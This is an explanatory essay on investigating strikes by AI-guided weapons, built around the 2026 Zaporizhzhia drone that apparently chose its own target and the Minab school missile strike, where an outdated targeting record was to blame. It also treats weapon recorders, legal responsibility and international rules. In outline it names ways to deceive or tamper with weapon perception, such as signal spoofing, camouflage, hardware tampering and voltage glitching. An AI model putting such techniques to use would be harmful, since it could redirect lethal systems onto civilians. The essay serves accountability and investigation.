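Investigators can use replay only if the weapon has stored its sensor data. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident used to test a data recorder for robots, called an ethical black box. A volunteer wore an exoskeleton, a mechanical frame that supports the body. Other volunteers then interviewed the wearer and witnesses and studied the recorded data to find out what happened, why, and how to prevent it. The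 exercise tested a method of investigation, and its recorder did not have to survive an explosion.

Storage space should not be an obstacle to recording uncompressed video. A colour frame of 640 by 640 pixels takes up about 1.2 megabytes, so a camera at 30 frames per second produces about 37 megabytes per second. A flight as long as Scaleout's 320-second test mission would produce about 12 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Standard lossy compression would save space but discard fine detail, so the detector might produce a different result in the replay.

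A munition is harder to investigate because it usually destroys its recorder along with itself. If it has a radio link, it could send the frame in which it chose its target, with the label and score, before impact. If it has no link, the ground station can still keep a copy of the software, weights and mission files that it loaded before launch. Investigators could check these files, but they would have no sensor data to replay.

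Locked processors protect a weapon's secrets from whoever captures it, but they also keep investigators out. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since restricted access so tightly that the same recovery would not be possible after a crash today. Investigators sometimes have to use an attacker's methods, such as the voltage glitching that gave researchers in Berlin access to two of Tesla's Autopilot computers. The drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia were unencrypted, so investigators did not face this obstacle.

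A recorder could avoid part of this conflict by using two keys. The weapon would carry a public key that can only encrypt, and the army would store the private key needed to decrypt the recordings somewhere safe. Someone who captured the weapon could not read the recordings, but the army's investigators could. Outside investigators would still need the army's cooperation. In the Benavides case a court could order access to the car's computer, but few outside investigators can force an army to give them access.

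## What investigations of weapon strikes have found

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had no pilot and that its own software was meant to pick the final target. On 28 February that year, two American cruise missiles had hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. People had approved that target, and the missiles seem to have flown where planners sent them. There is no public evidence that anyone deceived either weapon, but ruling out deception takes different evidence in each case.

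### The drone that hit a wall

The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which draws on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Operators had programmed the drone, a small fixed-wing Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station and then choose its exact aim point, most likely a propane tank, but it hit a wall first. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

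The first reports were different. The Ukrainian news site Glavnoe quoted the regional governor that day as saying that a drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there. Irtafax reported that Russian drones attacked several petrol stations in the city on 6 July, so early statements may have mixed up separate strikes. The point of impact matters because a drone that reached the station had probably finished navigating and begun to look for a tank, while one that hit a building on the way may not have reached that stage.

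### How investigators inferred autonomy

The drones carried an Nvidia computer but no antennas, which first led air-defence commanders to suspect that software was choosing the targets. Officials cited by Antena 3 said the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals. They also said Russia had launched the drones in waves, as it had in other suspected tests.

Each of these clues can be explained without autonomy. A drone without an antenna cannot receive a pilot's radio commands, but it can follow a route programmed before take-off. A pilot could also steer it through an optical fibre, though investigators would then expect to find fibre in the wreckage. Antena 3 argues that a drone on a fixed route would not need an Nvidia chip, but the drone also needed a fast computer to navigate by its stored terrain pictures, which weakens this argument.

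The contents of the computer are better evidence. Officials told Kramer that the module was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain pictures and read in the code which types of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. A drone that only flies to a fixed point does not need a list of target types. An older design, in which a pilot selects the target and the software only follows it, could use such a list, but it would also need a link to the pilot. Together, the list and the absence of a link make a strong case that the drone selected its own targets, although neither would be enough alone.

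The code shows what the drone could do, but not whether it did so on 6 July. If the drone crashed before it started looking for a tank, its software never selected a target on that flight.

Some of the evidence comes from the fatal drone and some from similar ones:

| Finding | The drone of 6 July | Similar drones |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna | Officials' account | A Molniya found about a week earlier, and intercepted V2Us |
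| No radio signals | Officials' account, for the whole group | No separate account |
| Jetson Orin computer | Officials' account | Reporters photographed two, and Nvidia identified the model |
| Terrain pictures and target types | Officials' account | Officials' account |

The earlier Molniya carried only a camera and a computer. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, published a picture of it and said he had previously seen this arrangement only on the V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also cites the V2U's behaviour in combat, including independent target selection and group flights coordinated by visual markings. It describes the V2U as only "likely" to be fully autonomous.

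Everything known about the fatal drone comes from one side in the war. Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, notes that the drone's wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article. The officials' account is specific and fits the other drones, so it is probably right. But an explosion can destroy a thin antenna, so its absence is harder to establish from a wreck than from an intact drone. An unencrypted module is also as easy to alter as to read. A forensic copy of the module with a documented chain of custody would let outside experts check the findings.

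Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo. News.ru relates that the Russian defence ministry reported a strike on a fuel depot near Zaporizhzhia that supplied Ukrainian military vehicles, but attributed it to a Geran, a different type of drone. News.ru does not mention the petrol station. On 1 July, the Russian outlet Life.ru had presented the Molniya without an antenna as a technical advance, but its source was Beskrestnov's own post. Media on both sides therefore agree about the design, but their reports are not independent.

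### Did perception fail at all?

Tom's Hardware reports that a drone hit an apartment block that it failed to clear on its approach. This does not necessarily mean that the drone misidentified anything. Its terrain matching may have given it the wrong position or height, or wind, a mechanical fault or gunfire may have made it lose height. The planned approach may also have been too low.

The angle of approach can determine whether a drone reaches its target. Suppose a block of flats 27 metres high stands 60 metres in front of a propane tank. A drone diving at the tank in a straight line clears the roof only if it descends more steeply than about 24 degrees. At 15 degrees, it hits the wall about 16 metres above the ground. The building also hides the tank from the camera on that line, so the drone would be flying towards a stored position or a tank it had seen earlier from higher up. The quality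 of its tank detector would make no difference at that moment.

Whether this was a perception failure depends partly on what the designers intended. If the software was supposed to detect buildings and missed this one, its perception failed, but if it had no function for detecting obstacles, it worked as built and the design was at fault. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, told Kramer that the drone had learned to track specific objects in virtual reality. Such training could leave it poor at recognising real tanks but would not explain why it hit a wall on the way to one.

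The published findings describe what somebody loaded onto the computer before launch. They do not include recorded images, detections or steering commands from the flight, which investigators would need to replay it. Investigators could partly fill this gap by carrying the camera and computer of an intact Molniya along the same approach, perhaps on another aircraft. This would show where the tank came into view and whether the software recognised it, but not whether a gust of wind or a damaged wing affected the original flight.

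Better perception would not have made this attack safe. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed these test flights at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres. People chose the station and trained the software to look for propane tanks, so a drone that worked perfectly could have caused a larger explosion where civilians were refuelling.

### The school that was still listed as a military site

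The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces for the strike in Minab, but weapons analysts recognised fragments of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. A Tomahawk used in this way flies to a location that people have selected, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

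The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab school strike. Most of what is known comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites more than two dozen current and former officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The officials described outdated intelligence, too little time, cuts to civilian protection and too much trust in software. The number of sources makes the general account credible, but officials who talk about an internal inquiry may want to shift blame to another office.

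The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch, painted walls and play markings in 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the database planners use for targets, so that database continued to list a military facility.

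According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and its replacement is years late. Some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The Minab error was therefore an unusually deadly result of a known weakness.

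Officials reportedly relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. However, the walls and the football pitch were already there by early 2019, seven years before the strike. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the people who looked at them may have missed what they showed. An inquiry would have to examine the images to find out which explanation is correct, and each calls for a different remedy.

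Several people, including intelligence staff, imagery specialists and lawyers, reviewed the target before the strike, according to The New Indian Express. They remained highly confident that it was a military target. If four reviewers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a false entry and worked independently, all four would miss it about 6 per cent of the time. If they all relied on the same entry, they could all miss it as much as 50 per cent of the time. A second sensor adds little for the same reason when one cause can fool both.

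An optional further check, called target vetting, tests the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it here. The team at US Central Command that assesses risks to civilians had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the site.

There is no evidence that the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software Central Command used, malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff prepare target lists. Anthropic's Claude model, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Work that used to take hours took minutes, and some staff expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. It later added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target,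 but these can find a contradiction only if they have access to both records, and the 2019 note was in a separate system.

If investigators had recovered complete flight data from the missiles, a replay would probably have shown two normal flights. The error was in the record that led people to choose the target. To find it, investigators have to establish who created the record, when the last image used to confirm it was taken, and whether any later note contradicted it. An autonomous weapon depends on similar records, such as its search area and its list of target types. In Zaporizhzhia, some of these records were on the drone, but Russia holds the information about why a petrol station was chosen.

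Access can be a problem even when a military investigates its own strikes. The Pentagon delayed its intelligence review of the Minab strike, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Investigators in a separate inquiry that began in March had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon had not released the results.

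### What the evidence excludes

The traces described earlier, which each kind of attack should leave on a recovered weapon, give clear answers for Minab but few for Zaporizhzhia.

| Explanation | Zaporizhzhia | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Scene attack | Not excluded | Very unlikely, because the school was openly a school |
| Signal attack | Not excluded | Very unlikely, because both missiles hit the listed site |
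| Network attack | False commands by radio excluded if there was no antenna; earlier changes to files or training data not excluded | No sign of one, and the history of the record explains the error |
| Hardware tampering | Not excluded | Very unlikely, because the missiles flew as planned |
| Ordinary error | Fits, in navigation, design or planning | Fits, in the target records and their review |

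The drone's missing control antenna is the only finding that rules out many explanations. It rules out a radio takeover of the controls during the flight. It rules out false satellite signals only if the drone also lacked a satellite receiver, and most accounts mention only the control antenna. Somebody could still have dazzled the camera. The defenders' plastic sheeting could have hidden a tank, but it is unclear whether the sheeting was already in place on 6 July, and it would not by itself explain why the drone hit a building.

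There is no sign that anyone altered this drone's Jetson board. The drone was cheap and experimental, and could have flown into the wall without any tampering. Tampering is possible in principle, because Russia cannot buy Jetson boards directly from Nvidia and gets them through resellers, any of whom could have handled the hardware.

The case against deception in Minab is much stronger. Feeding the missiles a false position would have sent them away from the site listed in the database, but they hit that site, the school and its grounds. An intruder could in theory have falsified the database, but the entry had once been correct and went out of date. This conclusion depends on officials' accounts of the inquiry. Publishing the entry's full history, with the date and author of each change, would settle the matter.

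### Who answers for a deceived weapon

The users of a weapon can be responsible for a strike on civilians even if nobody deceived the weapon. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was part of the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not binding, and the United States has denied the claims, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Authorities in Ukraine opened a criminal case over the 6 July attack for violations of the laws and customs of war.

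Deception complicates the question because someone else has influenced where the weapon strikes. The law of war generally permits camouflage, decoys and false information, but it also requires an attacker to check the target and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Jonathan Kwik's *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (2024), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, asks when those duties fall on a person who deceives a military AI system. Kwik proposes that an attacker's legal responsibilities may pass to that person if they could foresee that their countermeasure would cause harm.

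The extreme cases are fairly easy to judge. Suppose a soldier covers a truck with a pattern that stops a drone from recognising the truck, and the drone later hits a bus. The soldier only hid a target and had little reason to expect harm to the bus. If an engineer instead sends false signals to steer the same drone into a hospital, the engineer is using the enemy's weapon to carry out an attack.

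Satellite spoofing over a populated region is harder to judge. Defenders know that some of the drones they mislead will come down in villages, but they usually cannot tell where. Treating them as the attackers for any foreseeable harm would give them the duties of the army that launched the drones, while counting only harm to a specific, predictable victim would rarely make them responsible. A fair test would also consider what the drones would have hit without the spoofing. Someone who hides a propane tank from an attacking drone is protecting civilians, even if the drone then crashes nearby.

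Kwik's test also requires facts that investigators may be unable to obtain. The army that launched the weapon usually holds the evidence, and it has an obvious reason to say that the enemy deceived its weapon. Outsiders without access to that evidence cannot check the claim.

International texts deal more with preventing deception than with proving it. In 2019, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security and safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. This covers hardware access, network attacks and at least some false signals. But states need only "consider" these risks, and the principle does not mention keeping records or investigating a failure. Other principles call for accountability under international law and keep responsibility with humans.

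The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 is more demanding, though it binds only the American military. Weapons must be protected against tampering and cyberattack, and tests must show that they work as expected against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. The directive's definition of a failure includes spoofing, decoys and supply-chain infiltration, as well as human error and software faults. A commander therefore could not argue that no one was expected to anticipate enemy deception. People who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

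The directive refers to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Such documents would help investigators examine how engineers built and trained a model. Investigators would still need the sensor data from a particular strike, and the directive sets no standard for recording it. Separate Pentagon rules govern the reporting and investigation of possible violations of the law of war. The directive's tests apply to weapon systems, so they would not have exposed an outdated entry in a target database like the one behind the Minab strike.

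The text that the UN expert group agreed in September 2026 is not binding, so a state that disregards its passages on security, records or investigation breaks the law only if the same duty already exists elsewhere. States already have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces, whatever the weapon. That duty does not require them to fit weapons with a recorder, although an investigation may fail without one.

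The September text may not describe the drone in Zaporizhzhia. By the chair's explanation, the drone might not count if its operators had chosen the tanks at that station as a group and left it to pick one, but it would count if they had only sent it to the area to attack anything on its list. The mission files on the unencrypted computer might show which of these the operators did.
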